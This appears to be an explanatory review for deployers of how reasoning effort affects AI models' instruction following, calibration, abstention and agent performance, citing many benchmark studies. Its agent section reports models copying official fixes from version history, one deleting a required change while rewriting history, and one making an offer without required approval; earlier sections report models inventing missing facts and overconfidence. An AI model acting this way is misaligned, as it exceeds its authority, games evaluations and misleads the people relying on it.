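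Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report are doubtful. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku it wrote with thinking on has no commas, but they count it as a failure because the reasoning trace does. In another, the model had to repeat a request for a hotel advertisement in full and also avoid commas. With thinking off, it left out the request's last sentence, which contains a comma, and passed. With thinking on, it included that sentence and failed, though its copy was more complete.

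In the examples, thinking also helped with exact formatting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to end a cover letter with a fixed phrase and nothing after it. When it answered directly, it added a full stop. With thinking on, its trace included the point that nothing could follow the phrase, and its answer left the full stop out. This was one of the types of constraint that thinking made Qwen3 worse at following.

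To explain the losses, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. Their measure for one layer of the network is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} a_{t,j}$$

where *C* is the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and $a_{t,j}$ is the attention to token *j* while the model writes token *t*. In two small models, attention to the constraints during the answer was usually lower after reasoning. Some of that drop is automatic, because attention weights add up to one and a trace adds hundreds of tokens that share them. It is more telling that the drop was larger when reasoning led to a failure than when it led to a success.

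Li and colleagues tested four remedies. Adding worked examples to the prompt had little effect on most models and made several small ones much worse. Having a model review and revise its answer raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 79.5% to 87.6% on IFEval, but it lowered most scores on ComplexBench, a harder test with linked constraints. Letting the model decide whether to reason gave moderate gains. The most consistent remedy was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that predicted when reasoning would help. It raised Llama-3-8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%.

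These gains are relative to the reasoning prompt. Even with the classifier, 10 of the 13 models in the published results scored lower on IFEval than when they answered directly. For simple constraints and models of this kind, the easiest remedy was to leave out the request to think step by step.

### Constraints on mathematics answers

A deployer can't always turn reasoning off, because the task may need it. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test called MathIF to measure how well models follow instructions on such tasks. It consists of 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to contest level, each with one to three constraints such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. Of the 23 open reasoning models they tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on only 50.7% of problems.

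Compliance fell as traces got longer, although harder problems also draw longer traces. The study includes two experiments that avoid this trap. In one, the researchers made a small model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop, and it satisfied fewer constraints. In the other, they trained copies of the model with different limits on response length:

| Training limit | All constraints satisfied | Average mathematics score |
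|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that a long reasoning trace puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer. They tested this by repeating the constraints at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B then satisfied all of them on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. That is 65 more compliant answers and 26 fewer correct ones. Few deployers would accept this trade-off for drug doses, but some might if another program rejects anything in the wrong format.

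A deployer who runs an open model can insert such a reminder, but most commercial services don't let customers add text between the trace and the answer. A deployer can instead have the model solve the problem in one request and apply the format in a second request that uses little or no reasoning, though none of these studies tested this.

### Rules for the trace and rules for the answer

The haiku example did not separate whether the answer follows a rule from whether the trace does. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured both in *ReasonIF*. They gave six open reasoning models 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each with one rule, such as using a certain language or writing only in capitals. The rule applied to the trace in one condition and, in the other, to reasoning that the model had to write out in the visible response.

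On average, the models followed instructions in 57.3% of visible responses but only 15.6% of reasoning traces. No model produced a trace in JSON or all in capitals when told to. The models did better when told which language to reason in, and DeepSeek-R1 always used the language requested. Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised trace compliance by 16.6 points on average. Further training raised one model's trace compliance from 11% to 27%, but its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

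*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that later work also found that models largely fail to follow instructions in their reasoning traces, though they readily follow them in their answers. The paper calls this reassuring, because people who read traces to catch bad behaviour don't want models to control what appears there. If a product hides the trace, a broken rule in it doesn't harm the user. But a company that shows traces to customers can't assume the model will follow an instruction such as "never mention a competitor" in them.

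### Larger and newer models

Small open models are useful for this research because anyone can switch their thinking off, read their full traces and inspect their internal numbers. Tests on them can show that a small average change hides many changes in individual results. But none of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't show how large the loss on exact-form instructions is in those models. IFEval would reveal little about them anyway, since leading models now score close to its maximum.

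Harder tests with larger models mostly favour reasoning. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used 1,645 conversations written by people, each with a list of criteria that another model checked. The table gives the share of conversations in which the answer met every criterion:

| Model | Minimal thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 74.7% |
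| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% | 63.8% |

Most of the gain came from single requests with many instructions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by 11 points. GPT-5 did no better with thinking at following the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions.

A test closer to customer service gave a similar result. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 600 business queries and detailed rules on tone, format and scope. The grading model counted 1,202 violations with thinking off and 1,094 with it on, about two per answer in both modes.

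*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gains from thinking. Its tasks spread up to three constraints over a conversation of 4 to 10 user turns, and a program checks whether the final answer meets all of them. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and the 9B version's from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, which always reasons, scored 12.7% at low effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high.

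Thinking slightly lowered Qwen3's score on IFEval but greatly raised its successor's score on ComplexIF. Both the model and the test changed, so the reason is uncertain, but the mix of constraints may have contributed. One ComplexIF rule asks for several keywords a set number of times each, which resembles the counting rules that thinking helped with on IFEval. Real products also often ask for nested structure. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) examined 606 prompts from open-source applications that specified an output format, and 68% of them asked for one part nested inside another.

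A deployer whose product depends on exact form should test its formatting rules separately at each effort level. Whichever mode the model used, ordinary code can capitalize text, add the closing sentence or wrap the answer in quotation marks. But it can't extend a 247-word poem to 300 words, so a product with such a clean-up step has more to gain from thinking than its pass rate before clean-up suggests.

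## Whether reasoning makes a model's confidence more reliable

A company that can't have a person check every answer may have the model rate its confidence in each one, release the confident answers and send the rest to a reviewer. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Extended reasoning can change both a model's accuracy and its confidence, but not necessarily in the same direction or by the same amount.

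Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. For a perfectly calibrated model, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

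Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of a bin's answers that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and 0.15 means confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average.

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions in each mode and states the same confidence every time:

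| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated for every answer | 90% | 97% |
| Right answers | 75 | 78 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Errors a person sees, if answers below 95% go to review | 25 of 25 | 0 of 22 |

Thinking makes the model more accurate but worse calibrated. With thinking off, every answer falls below the 95% confidence threshold and goes to the reviewer, who can catch all 25 errors. With thinking on, no answer falls below the threshold, so 22 errors reach customers unchecked.

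The thinking-off mode is a poor filter too, since the reviewer has to read all 100 answers to find the 25 errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model could have an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy, which would give right and wrong answers the same confidence. A review queue also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Both modes in the example score 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

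Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. In the example, it is 0.210 with thinking off and 0.208 with thinking on, so a deployer who looked only at Brier scores would think the two modes equally safe.

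### Three studies that seem to disagree

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists mark many statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and had models guess them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses were 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On a second set of questions, about how strongly experts believe that various substances cause cancer, the average overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

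Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions and reported that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models on five benchmarks and varied the depth of reasoning for two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They concluded that these models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

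Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared:

| | What varied | What the confidence was about |
|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Thinking budget, from 0 to 24,576 tokens | The experts' confidence in a scientific claim |
| Yoon and colleagues | Mostly the model: reasoning or non-reasoning | The model's own answer |
| Mei and colleagues | Effort: low, medium or high | The model's own answer |

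The climate study's result is a warning to anyone who uses a model to judge the strength of evidence, but it doesn't measure calibration in the sense of the formula above, because the study didn't have Gemini rate its confidence in its own guesses. A model can overrate the evidence for a claim and still have low confidence in the label it picked. Gemini's accuracy rose from 41.7% with no thinking to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum, so it did not get steadily worse at the task with more thinking.

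Most of the comparisons by Yoon and colleagues were between separately trained models, so training may explain some of the difference. The exception is Qwen3-32B, which ran both with and without thinking. Its main results are doubtful because the published tables give identical figures for its thinking mode and another model, QwQ, on every set of questions. But in a separate test, where models expressed their confidence in words such as "highly likely", thinking lowered Qwen3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions. Its accuracy on NonambigQA barely changed (51.0% and 51.6%), so the better calibration there did not come from more right answers.

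This gain depended on how the researchers asked for the models' confidence. When they asked for a number instead of a phrase, Qwen3's ECE on NonambigQA was 0.379 with thinking off and 0.380 with it on, and two of the other three reasoning models were worse calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts. On TriviaQA, the reasoning models kept their advantage. A deployer who plans to use a numerical threshold should therefore test calibration with the exact wording the product will use.

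Mei and colleagues' average results are more positive than their headline suggests. On average across the five benchmarks, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where more reasoning produced few extra right answers.

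Their strongest evidence of overconfidence comes only from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy in that group is zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average stated confidence. That average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from low to high effort. The group is a poor guide to overall calibration because it leaves out every question that deeper reasoning corrected. Suppose that a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at low effort, always with 80% confidence, and 80 right at high effort, always with 90% confidence. Its confidence in the 20 remaining errors rises by 10 points, even though its ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

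A deployer who switches from low to high effort can't safely keep the old review threshold, even if the model is better calibrated. If a reviewer checks only answers below 85% confidence, they see all 40 errors at low effort but none of the 20 at high effort.

Together, the studies suggest that some reasoning usually makes a model's confidence more accurate than none, while the effect of further reasoning depends on whether it also produces more right answers. Yoon and colleagues, for example, interrupted reasoning traces at regular points and asked each time for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' confidence became more accurate as the trace went on, but forcing longer traces by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration.

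### Tests on newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ran GPT-5 at three effort levels on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of these were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort, compared with 0.1875 for random guesses at 25% confidence. As in the older studies, most of the benefit came from the first increase. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, part of that benefit may come from additional right answers.

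Estimating quantities is a harder test of confidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for figures such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each estimate, the model also had to give a range it was 95% sure contained the true value, but the ranges did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. At higher effort, models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, so reasoning can improve an estimate without making the stated range trustworthy. More effort generally did improve the ranges for forecasts in *QuantSightBench* (2026), though GPT-5.1 gained very little.

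Working through a problem can also make a model worse at judging whether it succeeded. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after solving each problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. In other subjects, confidence often became more informative after solving, as one would expect when a model has finished work to draw on. *CALIBER* (2026) cautions that the chance that a model will solve a problem is a different quantity from the chance that a particular answer is right.

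Current models differ widely in how overconfident they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. When the evidence was buried, models from six labs stated their confidence in 167 wrong answers. In 120 of these it was 80% or higher, so reviewing only answers below 80% would have missed those 120 errors.

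One reason may be that a model's stated confidence is more closely tied to whether it will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is true, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues. The study found the same pattern in four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and GPT-OSS-120B.

### Doubt in the reasoning trace

A deployer who can read the traces might treat expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", as a warning that the answer is wrong. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested how well such signs predict errors. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 small open models on six benchmarks, and had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in them. For each behaviour *b*, they calculated

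$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

Thinking models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, and comparison models did so in 4% to 28%. Among text-only models, responses with doubt were 13.9 points less accurate than those without. Harder questions could account for much of this gap, so the researchers also had the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and compared answers to the same problem. In the non-thinking version, answers with doubt were 9.4 points less accurate. In the thinking version, which expressed doubt more often, accuracy differed by only 0.6 points.

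The study reports that certainty matching the strength of the reasoning is a much better sign of a right answer. Responses from text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o judged that the two matched and 20.0% of the time when it judged that they didn't. But GPT-4o had been given the correct answer, so it may have judged the reasoning to be strong because the answer was right. A deployer judging a live answer doesn't have the correct answer to check against.

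Yoon and colleagues removed expressions of doubt, such as "I think" and "maybe", from one model's traces and asked for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.109, but AUROC also rose, from 0.782 to 0.837. The doubt had made the model less overconfident overall without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. When they instead removed the alternatives that the model had considered and rejected, ECE rose to 0.161 and AUROC fell to 0.734. Comparing several possible answers seems to make a model's confidence more reliable than hedging does.

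### Declining to answer

Sometimes a model should give no definite answer, which researchers call abstention. If a vet prescribes a drug at 5 mg per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, a model can't answer without the dog's weight. It should ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, used this example to introduce a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others are school mathematics problems stripped of everything but the final question. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were trained from. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often when they should have, and they often invented the missing facts.

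That comparison shows the effect of reasoning training, which a deployer can't undo by changing a setting. The researchers also varied the thinking budget of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the budget grew, the model became more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained less often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and no more often on another. R1 Distill followed the same trend, but changing the effort level of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, so more reasoning does not always make a model less willing to abstain.

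In their reasoning traces, models often questioned whether they had enough information, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. A system prompt is an easy partial remedy. When Kirichenko and colleagues added one that described when to abstain, both kinds of model abstained more, with no significant rise in needless abstention.

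These are old models, and current ones can do much better. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77% of questions correctly at high effort, 78% at "xhigh" and 79% at "max". Its net scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones and don't penalise abstention, were 64, 65 and 67. That works out to about 12 or 13 wrong answers per 100 questions at each level, so the extra effort added about two right answers per 100 without adding wrong ones.

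Even so, when Fable 5.2 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time instead of abstaining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate just by declining most questions, so a deployer should read this figure alongside accuracy.

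### Improving stated confidence

The usual right-or-wrong reward encourages models to guess when they are uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that also depends on the model's stated confidence *q*:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \bigl(q - \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\bigr)^2$$

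If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the best policy is to state the true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% receives an average reward of 0.36, and one that states 95% receives 0.24. With the ordinary reward, both would receive 0.6.

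A model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is right, so it earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence incurs no penalty, but it also earns no reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could make it advantageous to give wrong answers deliberately. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses about its reasoning.

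*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a simple formula fitted to a reasoning model's internal activations gave better-calibrated confidence estimates than the model's own statements. After Qwen3-14B was further trained to state such estimates, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kinds of question used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds.

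A deployer who uses a closed model can't do either of these things. But if the vendor makes the reasoning trace available, the deployer can have a second copy of the model look for flaws in it. When Mei and colleagues tried this, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The deployer can also correct the model's stated confidence afterwards. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct the overly narrow ranges in their study. They set aside 30% of the questions and divided the model's error on each by the width of its stated range. They found the value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed, and used it to rescale the ranges for the remaining questions. If that value is 2.5, for example, an estimate of 20 with a range of 18 to 22, which is 4 wide, gets a new range that extends 2.5 × 4 = 10 on either side, from 10 to 30. In most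 cases, the corrected ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The method needs questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the product will receive. A deployer who changes the effort level should repeat the correction, because the widths of the ranges may change too.

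## Effort levels in software and research agents

In an agent, the effort level applies to every step, so it also affects how often the agent checks its work and when it stops. Extra steps use a lot of compute because the model rereads the growing record of the task each time it acts.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels task by task in eight models: GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It used four benchmarks. The AIME 2026 mathematics contest and the GPQA science questions require a single answer to each problem, while Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro test models as agents. In Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the agent types commands into a computer. In the 44 tasks taken from SWE-Bench Pro, it repairs real software projects.

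### Tasks solved at a lower level and lost at a higher one

Let $s_e$ be the set of tasks that a model solves at effort level *e*. For a lower level $e_1$ and a higher level $e_2$, the regression set is

$$s_{e_1} \setminus s_{e_2}$$

which means the tasks that the model solved at the lower level but not at the higher one. If extra effort only ever added solutions, this set would be empty. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest levels. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh, the next level up, it lost eight tasks and gained five, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

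Each agent task ran only once per level, and an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next at the same setting. If chance alone had decided the 13 results that changed for GPT-5.6-sol, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. The drop is therefore no evidence that xhigh is worse than high.

Sun and colleagues checked the finding on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four published runs per effort level for five of their models. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed, and as lost if a model solved it at one level but failed all four runs at the next level up. Every model still lost at least one task with each increase in effort. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But these losses occurred at rates comparable to chance.

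Luck can produce many losses even under this stricter rule. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of solving a task on each run at both effort levels. At either level, it has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of failing all four runs and a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of counting the task as solved at the lower level and lost at the higher one is therefore 0.68 × 0.32, or 22%, even though the effort level made no difference.

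The regression sets show that a task solved at low effort can fail at high effort, but not that high effort makes particular tasks harder. Because a customer usually gets one run, a company that raises the effort level for every task should expect to lose some successes it had at the lower level, even if the average improves.

The average often improved with more effort, sometimes by a lot. From low to xhigh, GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy rose from 76% to 97% on AIME, where it attempted each problem ten times, and from 49% to 71% on Terminal-Bench. But Inkling did better on Terminal-Bench with reasoning off, solving 43% of the tasks, than at any of its four reasoning levels, where it solved between 29% and 37%.

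### Paying more for the same result

To measure wasted effort, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level. Extra effort could not have bought any more success on these tasks, and a model that could tell they were easy would have spent about the same at each level. Instead, costs rose steeply. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. More typical are GPT-5.6-sol's averages on SWE-Bench Pro:

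| Per task solved at every level | Low | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $0.27 | $1.24 |
| Cost of input tokens | $0.17 | $0.60 |
| Model calls | 14.7 | 28.4 |

Nearly half of the increase came from input tokens, because the agent took about twice as many steps and reread its history at each one. This finding is less likely than the regressions to be due to chance. On DeepSWE, with four runs per effort level, the average cost of such tasks rose with each increase in level for all five models.

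Disabling reasoning did not reliably save money. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every setting. Its bill was 4.58 times as high with reasoning off because the cost of the extra input outweighed the savings on reasoning tokens. Low effort can also use more tokens than higher effort. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which gives agents tasks in runs of five, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

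The bill also leaves out the time of anyone who waits for the agent. Sun and colleagues estimate the full cost as

$$C_{\text{full}} = C_{\text{API}} + \frac{w\,N_{\text{out}}}{3600\,r}$$

where $C_{\text{API}}$ is the bill, *w* is an hourly wage, $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens generated and *r* is the model's speed in tokens per second. At the average US wage of $33.54, the xhigh cost in the table rises from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the person does nothing else in the meantime. For an agent that runs overnight, the second term is close to zero.

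### What agents do with more effort

Higher effort also changed how the agents solved their tasks. The original SWE-Bench Pro gave the agent each project's version history, which could include the change that had fixed the problem. GPT-5.6-sol read that change on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. On one task with reasoning off, it wrote its own fix in 15 calls, which cost $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two were identical. That took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

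Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. At their highest levels, all eight models solved fewer tasks, by 11 to 30 percentage points. The published scores also show how much of the benefit of effort disappeared:

| Tasks solved, lowest to highest reasoning level | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% to 84% | 48% to 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 57% to 73% | 50% to 61% |
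| GPT-5.6-sol | 61% to 77% | 59% to 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% to 80% | 57% to 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66% to 70% | 55% to 43% |
| Inkling | 18% to 66% | 25% to 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% to 93% | 55% to 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59% to 84% | 55% to 73% |

The average gain from effort was about 26 points in the original version and 8 in the corrected one. With 44 tasks and one run each, a single row could easily shift by several points, and the scoring penalised high effort by counting any run that cost more than $5 as a failure. Even so, most of the apparent benefit depended on the agent being able to find an existing fix. Looking for one is sensible in a real project, but a deployer whose bugs are new should expect less from high effort than the original scores suggest.

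The agents also checked their own work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, it averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. On tasks that it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5, so some of the additional checking did not change the result. An agent can also check the wrong thing. GLM-5.2 passed a task that involved removing secrets from a software project when it ran at lower effort. At its highest effort, it checked more but failed because it also rewrote the project's history, deleting a change that the task required it to keep.

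*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) describes a similar shift. At higher effort levels, agents spent a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already had, and a larger share on fetching information, checking it and recovering from errors.

Higher effort can help by changing an agent's strategy. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve how an AI model is trained. At the lowest effort, they mostly adjusted settings, and only 8% of their submissions changed the learning algorithm itself, compared with 64% at the highest effort. *AI4AI-Bench* attributes the benefit of effort to these bolder attempts rather than to better execution of the same idea. A deployer who kept such an agent at low effort would get tidy submissions, but most would leave the learning algorithm unchanged and so miss the main benefit of higher effort.

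Effort did less for restraint. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, placed agents in simulated companies for a working day and graded them on things they had to do and things they had to leave alone. They ran nine models at two effort levels, three times per task:

| Checks passed | Lower effort | Higher effort | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things the agent had to do | 82.1% | 87.5% | 30% |
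| Things it had to refrain from | 72.1% | 74.9% | 10% |

In one task, the agent has to rebuild a TV schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. It must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check on one run but made the offer without approval on the other two. On one of those, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it. Across all tasks, it solved 84% at least once in three runs but only 50% in all three. The difference between the two rows just misses statistical significance in a task-by-task comparison. Still, a deployer can't assume that a setting that makes an agent more thorough will also keep it within its authority.

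### Choosing a level for each task

If no single effort level suits every task, a deployer could choose one for each. Sun and colleagues estimated the most this could achieve with an oracle router, which picks the cheapest level that solved each task. Nobody can deploy such a router, because it requires the results in advance. Its score also includes lucky successes. A task with a 50% chance of success at each of five levels has a 97% chance of being solved at one or more of them, and the oracle always picks a level that worked. A real router could not match that score even if it were given the exact difficulty of each task.

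In the second method, self-routing, the model read the task description and chose the lowest effort level it predicted would be enough. The results were not consistently better than assigning levels at random. The model had to choose before opening a file or running a command, and a description may give little indication of where the difficulty is.

Laddering avoids the prediction by starting the agent at its lowest reasoning level and checking the result externally, for example with a test suite. If the result fails, the agent starts over at its highest level. Sun and colleagues calculated the outcome from runs they already had, counting both attempts whenever the first failed.

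Laddering matched or beat always using the highest effort level for every model on every benchmark. The median saving was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks, but costs rose by 8% to 88% for four of them. Kimi K3's success rate there rose from 73% to 84% while its cost fell by 31%.

The success result is partly built into the method. With a perfect check, laddering solves everything that either attempt solves, so it can't do worse than the high-effort attempt alone. The saving is not automatic. If $c_L$ and $c_H$ are the costs of a low and a high run, and $p_L$ is the share of tasks solved at the low level, laddering is cheaper when

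$$c_L + (1 - p_L)\,c_H < c_H, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c_L}{c_H} < p_L$$

Laddering means running each task at low effort first and retrying the failures at high effort. Suppose a low-effort run costs a quarter as much as a high-effort one and solves 60% of tasks. Laddering then costs 0.25 + 0.40, or 65% of the price of using high effort throughout. If low effort solved only 20% of tasks, laddering would cost 105%. Both figures assume that tasks that fail at low effort cost no more than other tasks to run at high effort.

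Much of the improvement could come simply from having a second attempt. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare laddering with retries at the same level. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task for four models, with xhigh as the top level:

| | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
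| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Raising the effort level clearly helps beyond the benefit of a second try. Starting at xhigh solved the most tasks in every row, but whether it is worth the money depends on the model. Each additional solved task costs about $73 for GPT-5.6-sol. For GPT-5.6-luna, which solves almost nothing at low effort, it costs less than a dollar, so few deployers would have reason to start at low effort.

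All these figures assume that the check is right. Suppose that low effort solves 60 of 100 tasks and a retry corrects half of the wrong results. With a perfect check, laddering solves 80 tasks. If the check accepts half of the wrong first results, only 20 tasks are retried and 10 of those are corrected. Laddering then solves 70 tasks, and 20 wrong results are marked as passing. If high effort throughout would have solved 75, the deployer would have done better without the ladder.

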